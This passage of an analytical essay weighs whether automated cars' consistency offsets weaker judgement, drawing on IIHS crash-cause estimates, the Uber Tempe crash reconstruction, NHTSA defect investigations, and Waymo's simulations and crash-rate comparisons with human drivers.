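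| Type of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% involved only this type |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
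| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | 17% |

The percentages for planning, execution and prediction cover only crashes outside the top two rows, and they overlap because one crash can involve several errors. The study assumed that automated drivers would prevent the crashes in the top two rows, which make up 33% of the total. Early news coverage gave 24% and 34%, but the published paper revised these to 23% and 33%. The other two-thirds of crashes could remain if automated drivers otherwise made the same mistakes as people. Some of these were not attributed to driver error. IIHS's *Autonomous vehicle design should take nothing for granted* (2020) attributes 2% of all crashes to vehicle failure and 4% to unknown causes.

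A third is only a rough estimate of the share due to lapses. It is too high in that it includes crashes caused by a blocked view, which is not a lapse. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) also notes that preventing all the crashes in this third would take perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. The estimate is too low in that it leaves out crashes where the driver also made another type of error, such as following too closely while texting. According to *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022), the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it missed the hours after most bars close. It was also done before most drivers had smartphones.

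Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, non-profits and universities, objected to the study on the day IIHS announced it. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE argued that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. The study blamed such driving for 38% of crashes, and adding this to the original 34% makes 72%. In a longer reply, described in Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, PAVE also objected to the premise that cars might not respond safely to what they perceive, comparing it to observing that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round".

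The total of 72% is only a rough figure. PAVE reached 38% by adding 23% for speeding to 15% for illegal manoeuvres, but some crashes involved both. Planning errors overlap in Mueller's slides too, where the separate kinds add up to 44% of crashes although only 41% had any. Some crashes may also have involved both speeding and a poor evasive manoeuvre, and a crash that involved speeding might still have happened at a legal speed. PAVE also described the 34% as a share of road deaths, but the study counted crashes of all severities above its threshold.

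PAVE was right that automated drivers need not copy human choices, but the extra 38% depends on how engineers program the car to drive, not on consistency. A car programmed to drive ten miles an hour over the limit would do so every day. Any safety gained from better decisions about speed therefore doesn't support the claim that a steady driver can be safer despite worse judgement.

A legal speed can also be unsafe. In one of Mueller's examples, a 1993 Toyota Camry travelling near the 40-mile-an-hour limit skidded on standing water on a downhill bend, crossed the road and hit a utility pole. Investigators gave its bald rear tyres as the immediate reason and excessive speed for the conditions as a contributing factor. A car that only kept to the limit might have entered the bend just as fast.

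Young's analysis of the filmed crashes suggests that driving too fast for the conditions is more dangerous than exceeding the speed limit. After he excluded drivers who were also distracted, impaired or making other errors, exceeding the limit raised the odds of a crash 5.4 times, while driving within the limit but too fast for the conditions raised them 71.5 times. Hindsight may inflate the larger figure, because a coder who has just watched a car slide off a bend will readily call its speed unsafe. Still, to prevent such crashes, an automated driver must recognise when a legal speed is too fast, which requires the ordinary judgement that the argument assumes may be weak.

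Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, expect widespread automation to eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers. They are less sure it will eliminate crashes for which no driver is directly responsible, where an automated driver would have to do better than a blameless human.

### How much worse the automated driver can be

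The share of crashes that comes from lapses sets a limit on how much weaker an automated driver's ordinary driving can be. Let *r* be the crash rate of an attentive human. Suppose drivers spend a fraction *p* of their miles in a lapse, during which they are *R* times as likely to crash. The average human crash rate is then

(1 − *p*) · *r* + *p* · *R* · *r* = *r* · (1 − *p* + *pR*)

A driver who never has a lapse, but who is always *k* times as crash-prone as the attentive human, has a rate of *k* · *r*. The two rates are equal when

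*k* = 1 − *p* + *pR*

If lapses take up 5% of miles and make a crash 20 times as likely, *k* is 0.95 + 1, or 1.95. The lapse-free driver could then crash almost twice as often as an attentive human and still match the human average. Rarer but more dangerous lapses can have the same effect. If they take up 1% of miles and make a crash 96 times as likely, *k* is also 1.95.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, though 5% is realistic for handling an electronic device. NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* reports that roadside observers saw 4.5% of drivers doing this, up from 2.2% in 2015. But a risk ratio of 20 is too high for phones. IIHS's analysis of the filmed crashes put the odds of crashing while handling one at about five times normal, which gives a *k* of only 1.18. Drunk driving would have to account for much of the remaining lapse risk in the example.

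It is often easier to start from the share of crashes that an end to lapses would prevent. Call this share *s*. Without lapses the human rate would fall from *k* · *r* to *r*, so *s* = 1 − 1/*k*. Rearranging gives

*k* = 1/(1 − *s*)

| Estimate | Share of harm removed | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes from incapacitation alone, from Mueller and colleagues | 10% | 1.11 |
| Deaths involving alcohol, if alcohol caused them all | 30% | 1.43 |
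| The IIHS third | 33% | 1.49 |
| Crashes due to distraction, if it doubles the risk | 34% | 1.52 |
| Deaths involving any recorded lapse, at most | 40% | 1.67 |
| Illustration with *p* = 5% and *R* = 20 | 49% | 1.95 |
| PAVE's total, including speeding and law-breaking | 72% | 3.57 |

Leaving out PAVE's total, which depends on better decisions, most of the data-based estimates imply that an automated driver could be about 1.4 to 1.7 times as crash-prone as an attentive human and still match human safety overall. This supports a modest form of the first premise. Lapses cause a substantial part of the harm, but probably less than half. The threshold model's invented lapses, by contrast, made crashes about 43 times as common.

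The allowance applies to crash risk, and a small decline in judgement can exceed it. The alert human in the threshold model would crash 1.95 times as often if they braked about 0.03 seconds later on average. The bell curve's thin tails exaggerate this sensitivity, but "1.5 times as crash-prone" still does not mean that a driver can be 50% worse at judging gaps or distances.

The allowance also has to cover the automated driver's new failures, and it must be checked separately for deaths and for minor crashes. The IIHS estimate of one third assumes that every vehicle on the road is automated. A robotaxi in ordinary traffic removes only the lapses of the human driver it replaces, and a drunk driver can still hit it.

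Waymo's cars appear to have reduced crashes by much more than the third that IIHS attributed to lapses in 2020. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from the association of state highway-safety offices, cites a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes per mile. If the comparison is fair, either lapses cause more crashes than IIHS estimated or Waymo's ordinary driving is better than an attentive person's.

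### Who has the lapses

The formula describes an average driver who spends a few miles in every hundred drunk or looking at a phone, but some people have many more lapses than others. NHTSA found that among drivers in fatal crashes, 6% of those over the alcohol limit had a drink-driving conviction from the previous five years, compared with 2% of those who had not been drinking. The difference suggests that some people drink and drive repeatedly, although most of the drivers over the limit had no such conviction.

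Crash rates also differ widely between drivers. *How autonomous driving features rank against human drivers* (Scott, 2019), a paper for the actuarial firm Milliman, describes work with Zendrive, a company that measures driving through phone sensors. Zendrive scored each driver on 14 days of driving, and the analysts then counted later collisions. The best-scoring tenth of drivers had 0.26 times the average collision rate and the worst tenth had 3.64 times, a fourteenfold gap. Because the analysts ranked drivers before counting their collisions, no one could reach the best tenth through good luck alone.

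If everyone drove the same distance, the worst tenth of drivers would account for 36% of all collisions. They raise the average collision rate so much that even the sixth-safest tenth falls slightly below it, at 0.96 times the average. An automated driver that matched the average would therefore crash more often than most people do.

Some of this gap between drivers comes from lapses, because picking up a phone during a trip worsens the score. Some may come from where people drive, since collisions are less likely on quiet roads. The rest presumably reflects lasting differences in skill and caution, such as how much distance a driver usually keeps from the car ahead. The lapse formula does not include those lasting differences.

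An automated driver removes both kinds of variation. When it takes over from someone who usually drives well but is drunk tonight, it replaces that person's worst driving. But if it drives every trip for everyone, it also replaces the best drivers, and everyone ends up with the same crash rate. For a driver who never has lapses, *p* is zero and *k* is 1, so an automated driver with worse ordinary judgement would make that person less safe. Even an automated driver of average safety would nearly quadruple the collision rate for someone in Scott's best tenth.

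Imagine ten drivers who all cover the same distance. Nine never have a lapse, so each crashes at the attentive rate, set here at 1. The tenth spends half of their own miles in a lapse, at 20 times the risk, and so has a rate of 0.5 + 10, or 10.5. Lapses still take up 5% of the group's miles, and the average rate is still 1.95. Suppose an automated driver has a rate of 1.5. If it replaces all ten people, the average falls to 1.5. If it replaces only the tenth, the average falls to 1.05. If it replaces the nine careful drivers but not the tenth, the average rises to 2.4.

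## Whether automated drivers are in fact consistent

The argument's second premise is that automated drivers have no lapses comparable to those of people. Goldberg's formulas had none. They always gave the same rating for the same scores, and because each was a weighted sum, a small change in one score changed the rating only slightly. Driving software also gives the same output for the same input, but often a small change in the input can change the output a great deal. The software can also change overnight, when the company sends out a new version.

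The premise therefore involves three properties. *Repeatability* means giving the same output for an identical input. *Stability* means behaving similarly in nearly identical scenes. *Continuity* means behaving the same way after a software update.

Software with fixed settings usually gives the same output for the same input, and engineers rely on this when they replay a recorded drive to find a fault. But this repeatability does little for safety on the road, because the input is never exactly the same twice. The sun moves, or a parked van stands half a metre further out. An unstable program can fail in a scene that differs only slightly from thousands it has handled well, and to an observer the failure would look much like a human driver's lapse.

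### How a small change can flip a decision

Many automated drivers process a scene in three stages. Perception finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classifies them and tracks their movement. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning then chooses the car's speed and steering.

Suppose perception rates an object as 51% likely to be a bicycle and 49% likely to be something unknown. A little glare could reverse those figures. The software that Uber was testing in 2018 handled the two cases very differently, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Prediction generally assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and planning ignored the object unless it was directly in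 the car's path. A shift of two percentage points could therefore make the software treat a moving cyclist as stationary and ignore them.

Partial occlusion can have a similar effect. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* describes a hypothetical car approaching a crosswalk at night. The car is less confident in its classification of a person there because the light is poor and the person is partly hidden, so it responds late and nearly hits them. If perception misses an object completely, the later stages can't correct the error, because planning treats that part of the road as empty.

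### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road, away from any crosswalk. The software was a prototype, and Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to step in during emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the pedestrian.

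| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
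| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 miles per hour, and braked only afterwards.

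Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. Without them it had no record of her movement, so she reappeared in the car's model each time as a new, stationary object.

Unstable classification was only part of the problem, and a steady "bicycle" label might not have saved her. The software classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for most of that time it predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only after continuously classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In Kahneman's terms, the changing labels were noise and the assumption about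 lanes was bias.

The car had enough time to stop. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 41 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about 2.1 seconds. Radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

The braking rules were also unstable, because a slightly more urgent situation could lead to much less braking. If avoiding a collision required less braking than the software's limit, the car could brake at once. If it required more, the software suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within the limit, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

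None of this was a lapse in the ordinary sense. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this car had driven the same stretch of road less than half an hour earlier.

Volvo later tested how the SUV's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, would have performed. It simulated 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Varying a scene slightly and looking at the worst result tests stability directly, which replaying a single recording cannot do.

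### Braking for nothing and failing to see

Uber told investigators that it suppressed emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Any automated driver that brakes at the faintest sign of a hazard will sometimes brake for nothing, but waiting for stronger evidence means it will sometimes brake too late. US defect investigations have found both problems.

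NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) examines needless braking under partial automation. It covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, driving with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD). Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 incidents, including 1,182 complaints made directly to it, but no crashes.

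NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this did not mean there was no defect. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, but complaints also tended to follow publicity, so the decline may overstate the improvement. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which robotaxi passengers cannot do.

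Fully automated cars have braked needlessly too, with worse results. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records four crashes and three injuries among 258 vehicles run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. NHTSA closed its investigation on 31 March 2025, after Zoox issued a recall. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that one of the faults could make the software brake too hard if a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk just as the car's light turned green. Such braking would seem random to a motorcyclist behind the car, even if the software responded the same way every time those conditions occurred.

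Poor visibility can produce the opposite error. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's partial automation was operating in glare, airborne dust or similar conditions. The software is supposed to detect when poor visibility degrades its cameras' view and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. The trade publication Just Auto reports that in several of them the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

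In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and Just Auto reports that the agency was looking at six more crashes that may be related. The case was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes.

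Poor visibility also affects driverless cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox vehicle that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. It drove into an active fire scene with no cones around it, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox updated the software on all 105 of its vehicles on public roads, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

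Driving worse than usual because of glare or smoke is a lapse by the definition used for people. A person dazzled by the sun can also miss the car ahead, but most people notice that they can't see and slow down. The software in the Tesla cases often failed to detect the problem, so the car kept driving as if its cameras were working normally.

### What an update changes

A successful software update deliberately changes how an automated driver behaves. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer prevent a collision. Uber told investigators that the new version would have correctly identified the woman the car hit and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This was the company's own account of a crash its engineers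 had studied closely, so it is only weak evidence of how the new version would handle unfamiliar scenes.

An update can also worsen something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. Tesla may have caused one in mid-2021, when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Drivers' complaints of unexpected braking began to rise that November, and went from 99 at the end of the year to 314 by mid-February. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data matched the change in sensors, but did not conclude that the change was the cause. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how it defines and measures regressions, and for material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

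Other updates leave the original error in place. Most of the reported incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses happened after the company had finished installing its fix, and this led NHTSA to open an inquiry in November 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes that same month, a few days after an update meant to prevent it. The updates may still have made these errors less frequent.

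A crash record is harder to interpret when the driving software changes over time. A fleet's crash rate usually combines several software versions, so a bad one can easily go unnoticed. If ten versions each drive the same distance and one crashes twice as often as each of the others, the combined rate is only 10% higher than it would be without that version. Human drivers also change, but not all at once, as a fleet can when its software is updated.

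### Measuring variation in acceleration

Variation in a car's movement is easier to measure than rare errors of perception. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared human and automated driving in the United States, Europe and China. Their human data came from drone footage and included more than 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Two of the nine automated datasets in their main results, Waymo and Argoverse 2, came from self-driving car projects. The other seven came from partially automated cars, mostly using adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and the gap to the car ahead.

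For each vehicle, a neural network used the previous 2.4 seconds of driving to forecast acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for that forecast. The researchers divided each forecast error by its predicted standard deviation and measured how often the result was large. They found that a shifted power law fitted these results much better than a bell curve did:

δ = (1 + *x*/*a*)^(−1/|*k*|)

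Here δ is the share of errors larger than *x* predicted standard deviations, and *a* sets the scale. The researchers fix *a* at 5 and call |*k*| the Risk Index. A higher index means a heavier tail, with more of the extreme accelerations that the network failed to forecast.

The average index was 0.210 for human drivers and 0.209 for automated ones, so the study does not show that automated driving is steadier. The difference between human driving at intersections (0.220) and on highways (0.204) was larger than the difference between human and automated driving. One automated controller scored much lower, at 0.127. It used a simple hand-tuned rule to set acceleration from the car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the averages match because many automated systems learn by imitating people. This explanation is less convincing for adaptive cruise control,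 which usually follows a programmed rule for keeping its distance.

The heavy tails matter because the threshold model assumed that drivers' errors follow a bell curve. At an index of 0.209, about 3.6% of forecast errors exceed five predicted standard deviations, compared with about one in 1.7 million under a bell curve. A bell curve can therefore badly underestimate rare events, though braking delays need not follow the same pattern as forecast errors.

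Part of the tail may come from the forecasts. For Toyota Corollas on adaptive cruise control, the fitted curve puts about 21% of errors beyond five predicted standard deviations. In any distribution, at most 4% of values can be more than five true standard deviations from the average, so the network must have underestimated how much those cars' acceleration varied. Because the index depends on the predicted spread, it also doesn't measure total variation. A car could speed up and slow down a lot and still score low if the network forecast the range well.

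Chen and colleagues also used the power law in a traffic simulation. Simulated human drivers crashed 3.1 times per million miles, close to the real figure of about 2, and simulated automated drivers crashed 1.3 times. When a bell curve was used instead, the simulated humans had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. This suggests that the power law is useful for modelling collisions between vehicles. But the simulation generates accelerations among surrounding vehicles, so it can't show how often a car would mistake a pedestrian for a bicycle.

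Low variation in speed or following distance is poor evidence about rare failures. In the Tempe crash, the car's speed stayed between 44.1 and 44.8 miles per hour from 5.8 to 2.5 seconds before impact, while the software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman the car hit.

### Which lapses automation removes

Automation eliminates drunk, drowsy, angry and distracted driving, provided safety doesn't depend on a person who can still have these lapses, as it did in Tempe.

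The IIHS estimate also removed the 23% of crashes caused only by errors of sensing and perceiving. Sensors that face in every direction don't look away from the road, but software can still recognise a hazard too late or miss it. If automated drivers prevented every crash caused by incapacitation but only half of those caused by sensing errors, the share removed would fall from 33% to 21.5% and the break-even *k* from 1.49 to 1.27, leaving much less room for weak judgement.

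Automation also adds erratic errors that are rare in sober, attentive people, such as repeatedly reclassifying the same pedestrian or braking hard on an empty road, and software updates can introduce more. These errors depend on the scene and the software version, whereas human lapses depend mostly on the driver's condition and can happen on any road. Engineers can therefore replay a recorded failure, change the software and test it on the same scene, which isn't possible with a drunk driver. Until they fix the error, it can recur in similar scenes.

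## What crash records show so far

Crash records show the combined effect of the lapses that automation removes and the errors it adds, but not how much of that effect comes from consistency. A Waymo simulation comes closer to isolating consistency because it includes an imaginary human driver who reacts normally but never has a lapse.

### An imaginary driver who is always attentive

This driver is the attentive-driver model, which Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It starts with an expectation, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. Once enough contrary evidence has built up, it brakes hard, with or without a swerve. Waymo based the response times on recordings of crashes and near-crashes involving drivers who were watching the road. In the same situation, the model always responds after the same delay.

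*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulates how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, put the software in the place of one driver at a time, which gave 91 simulations of 72 crashes. An early version of the paper came out in 2022, so the results describe that year's software.

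In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the conflict. It did not make that move, and no crash followed. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's move. It avoided 20 of these crashes without emergency action, for example by slowing early, and in 3 cases another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 conflicts required sudden braking or steering, and the researchers tested the attentive-driver model on those.

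The model prevented 10 of the 16 crashes (62.5%) and cut the total risk of serious injury by 84% compared with the original crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 (75%) and cut the risk by 93%. Every remaining crash involved a vehicle turning left across the simulated car's path. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the software did better mainly because it responded sooner. In three of its six crashes, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

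The 84% reduction in serious injuries may not come from ending lapses alone, because Waymo's software also helped the modelled attentive driver. The model takes over only when the conflict begins, at the speed and position set by Waymo's software. If the original driver was speeding, the model starts from a legal speed. In one case the model crashed at a slightly higher speed than the original driver, with a slightly worse outcome, because the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit and Waymo's software was travelling at the limit.

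The choice of crashes also favours any replacement driver. Every crash in the set was fatal, but some of the original drivers would have braked sooner and avoided the crash if given a second chance. The set also leaves out the occasions when people coped but Waymo's software might not have.

Waymo's lead over the modelled attentive driver depends on two crashes that its software prevented and the model did not. If the software and the model were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance of both crashes favouring Waymo. The software also had a lower injury risk in the four crashes that neither prevented, but these all involved the same kind of manoeuvre.

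Waymo designed the model, ran the simulations and supplied the software under test. It took some precautions against biasing the results in its own favour. The engineers who reconstructed the crashes did not know what the reconstructions were for, and Waymo simulated the car with its computers running slowly. But it did not simulate component failures or extreme computing delays, which are the machine faults most like human lapses.

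Scanlon and colleagues write that a driver who always responded to conflicts as well as the average human would probably crash much less often than real people, whose performance varies with distraction and impairment. They offer this as an explanation of a diagram, not as a result. Researchers could test it by slowing the attentive-driver model's responses step by step until it did as much harm as real drivers in a representative set of conflicts. This would show how slowly a perfectly consistent driver can respond before it does more harm than they do. The paper mentions versions of the model with other response times but gives results for only one.

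### The IIHS comparison

The 68% reduction in crashes that GHSA cited comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas. The comparison was difficult mainly because automated cars have stricter reporting rules.

Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they settled them. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, they judged 159 (22%) to be definitely or possibly reportable. In 64 of the 159, a Waymo car was driving with nobody at the wheel.

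| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall human rate gives the most weight to the areas where people drive most. Weighting by Waymo's mileage instead lowers that rate to 3.84 and the reduction to 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result. The Austin result is less favourable, but it rests on only two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

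The judgements about police reports matter more. The researchers left out 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. If they had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But for Waymo's rate to match the human rate, they would have to have wrongly left out about 139 of the 308, or 45%. They also counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

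The types of crash better indicate what consistency might contribute. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 2 times, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate, a reduction of 91%. Never looking away from the road should prevent many of these crashes, but so would keeping a long gap. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars. This difference could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

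We would expect roughly that contrast if automation removed a driver's own lapses but not those of the driver behind. Needless braking should lead to more collisions from behind. Waymo's cars may sometimes brake for nothing, but not often enough to raise their rate of such collisions above the human rate.

The data end in December 2024 and exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate. They also cover whole urban areas, although Waymo served only parts of them. The San Francisco area, for example, includes Oakland. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets than humans did, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for it.

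### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on ordinary streets in five areas. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The early result from Austin did not last. After 21 million miles there, Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 84%.

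Waymo builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark's count of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74%.

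The choice of streets can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues used. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with traffic on dense city streets instead of the whole urban area. Even against their lower human rate, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was about three-quarters lower, though they had only five such crashes.

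*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that several researchers were not convinced by these comparisons. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. He also wanted controlled experiments and raw data from a source independent of Waymo. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Anyone can download these and repeat its calculations, but doing so does not show whether the human drivers in the benchmark faced equally difficult conditions. For instance, Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

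Another objection is that robotaxis are often empty. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that they drive about half their miles with nobody inside and estimated that they carry one passenger for the other half, an average of half a person per car. An ordinary taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger about half the time, an average of one and a half people. Even if the two crashed equally often, a robotaxi would have only a third as many occupants to injure. Waymo answers that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed have also fallen by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. This suggests that empty seats explain little of the overall reduction.

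The comparison is also between a modern fleet and human-driven cars of all ages, many of which lack automatic emergency braking. Waymo's remote staff can advise the software in confusing situations, so the crash record depends partly on people, who can also have lapses. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include how much of this help the cars receive.

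In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that Waymo's changing software makes firm conclusions difficult. Waymo published the same figures for the period up to December 2025, which allows a rough check. Subtracting them from the June 2026 totals leaves about 100 million miles, mostly from the first half of 2026, with around 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. The recent software has therefore done about as well as earlier versions, at least on crashes frequent enough to measure.

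Waymo's published crash reduction does not include freeways. In November 2026, after the incidents in closed lanes, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have affected an injury-crash rate even if it had included freeways.

### Whether the low crash rate comes from consistency

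Even if Waymo's comparison is fair, it does not confirm that a driver with worse judgement can be safer. If lapses cause a third of human crashes, as the IIHS study of 2020 suggested, a human without lapses would still have 67% of the average driver's crashes. Waymo's cars have 18% of the benchmark's injury crashes, which is about a quarter of what an attentive human would have (0.18/0.67 = 0.27). Using Teoh and colleagues' reduction of 68%, they have about half (0.32/0.67 = 0.48).

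The argument about consistency would apply only if this ratio were above 1. Unless lapses cause far more crashes than IIHS estimated, much of the difference must come from some other advantage, such as better judgement, more cautious driving, newer cars or easier conditions.

The pattern of injury crashes supports this. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 its benchmark predicts. Many human crashes at junctions involve a driver who misjudges a gap or runs a red light while awake and watching the road. Preventing nearly all junction crashes therefore probably takes good decisions and obedience to traffic law as well as constant attention. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the benchmark and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes in which another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which Waymo's own good driving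 often can't prevent.

The Chandler simulations also suggest that early decisions matter. Waymo's software avoided 72 of the 91 simulated crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, by obeying traffic rules, choosing safe gaps and slowing down when another driver began to behave oddly. The attentive-driver model can't show whether a careful human would have done as well, because it only simulates a driver's response after a conflict has begun.

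A crash rate for attentive humans could show how much safer people are without lapses, and it could be compared with Waymo's rate. But Waymo notes that nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Police can count the crashes of sober drivers, but they have no record of the miles that sober, attentive people drive without crashing.

### Fleets that drove less well

A better test of the argument would be a fleet whose ordinary driving was clearly weaker than a person's. The nearest example with published mileage is Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors closed in 2024. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares Cruise with Waymo and with Uber's human drivers on San Francisco streets, excluding freeways.

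| Drivers in San Francisco | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
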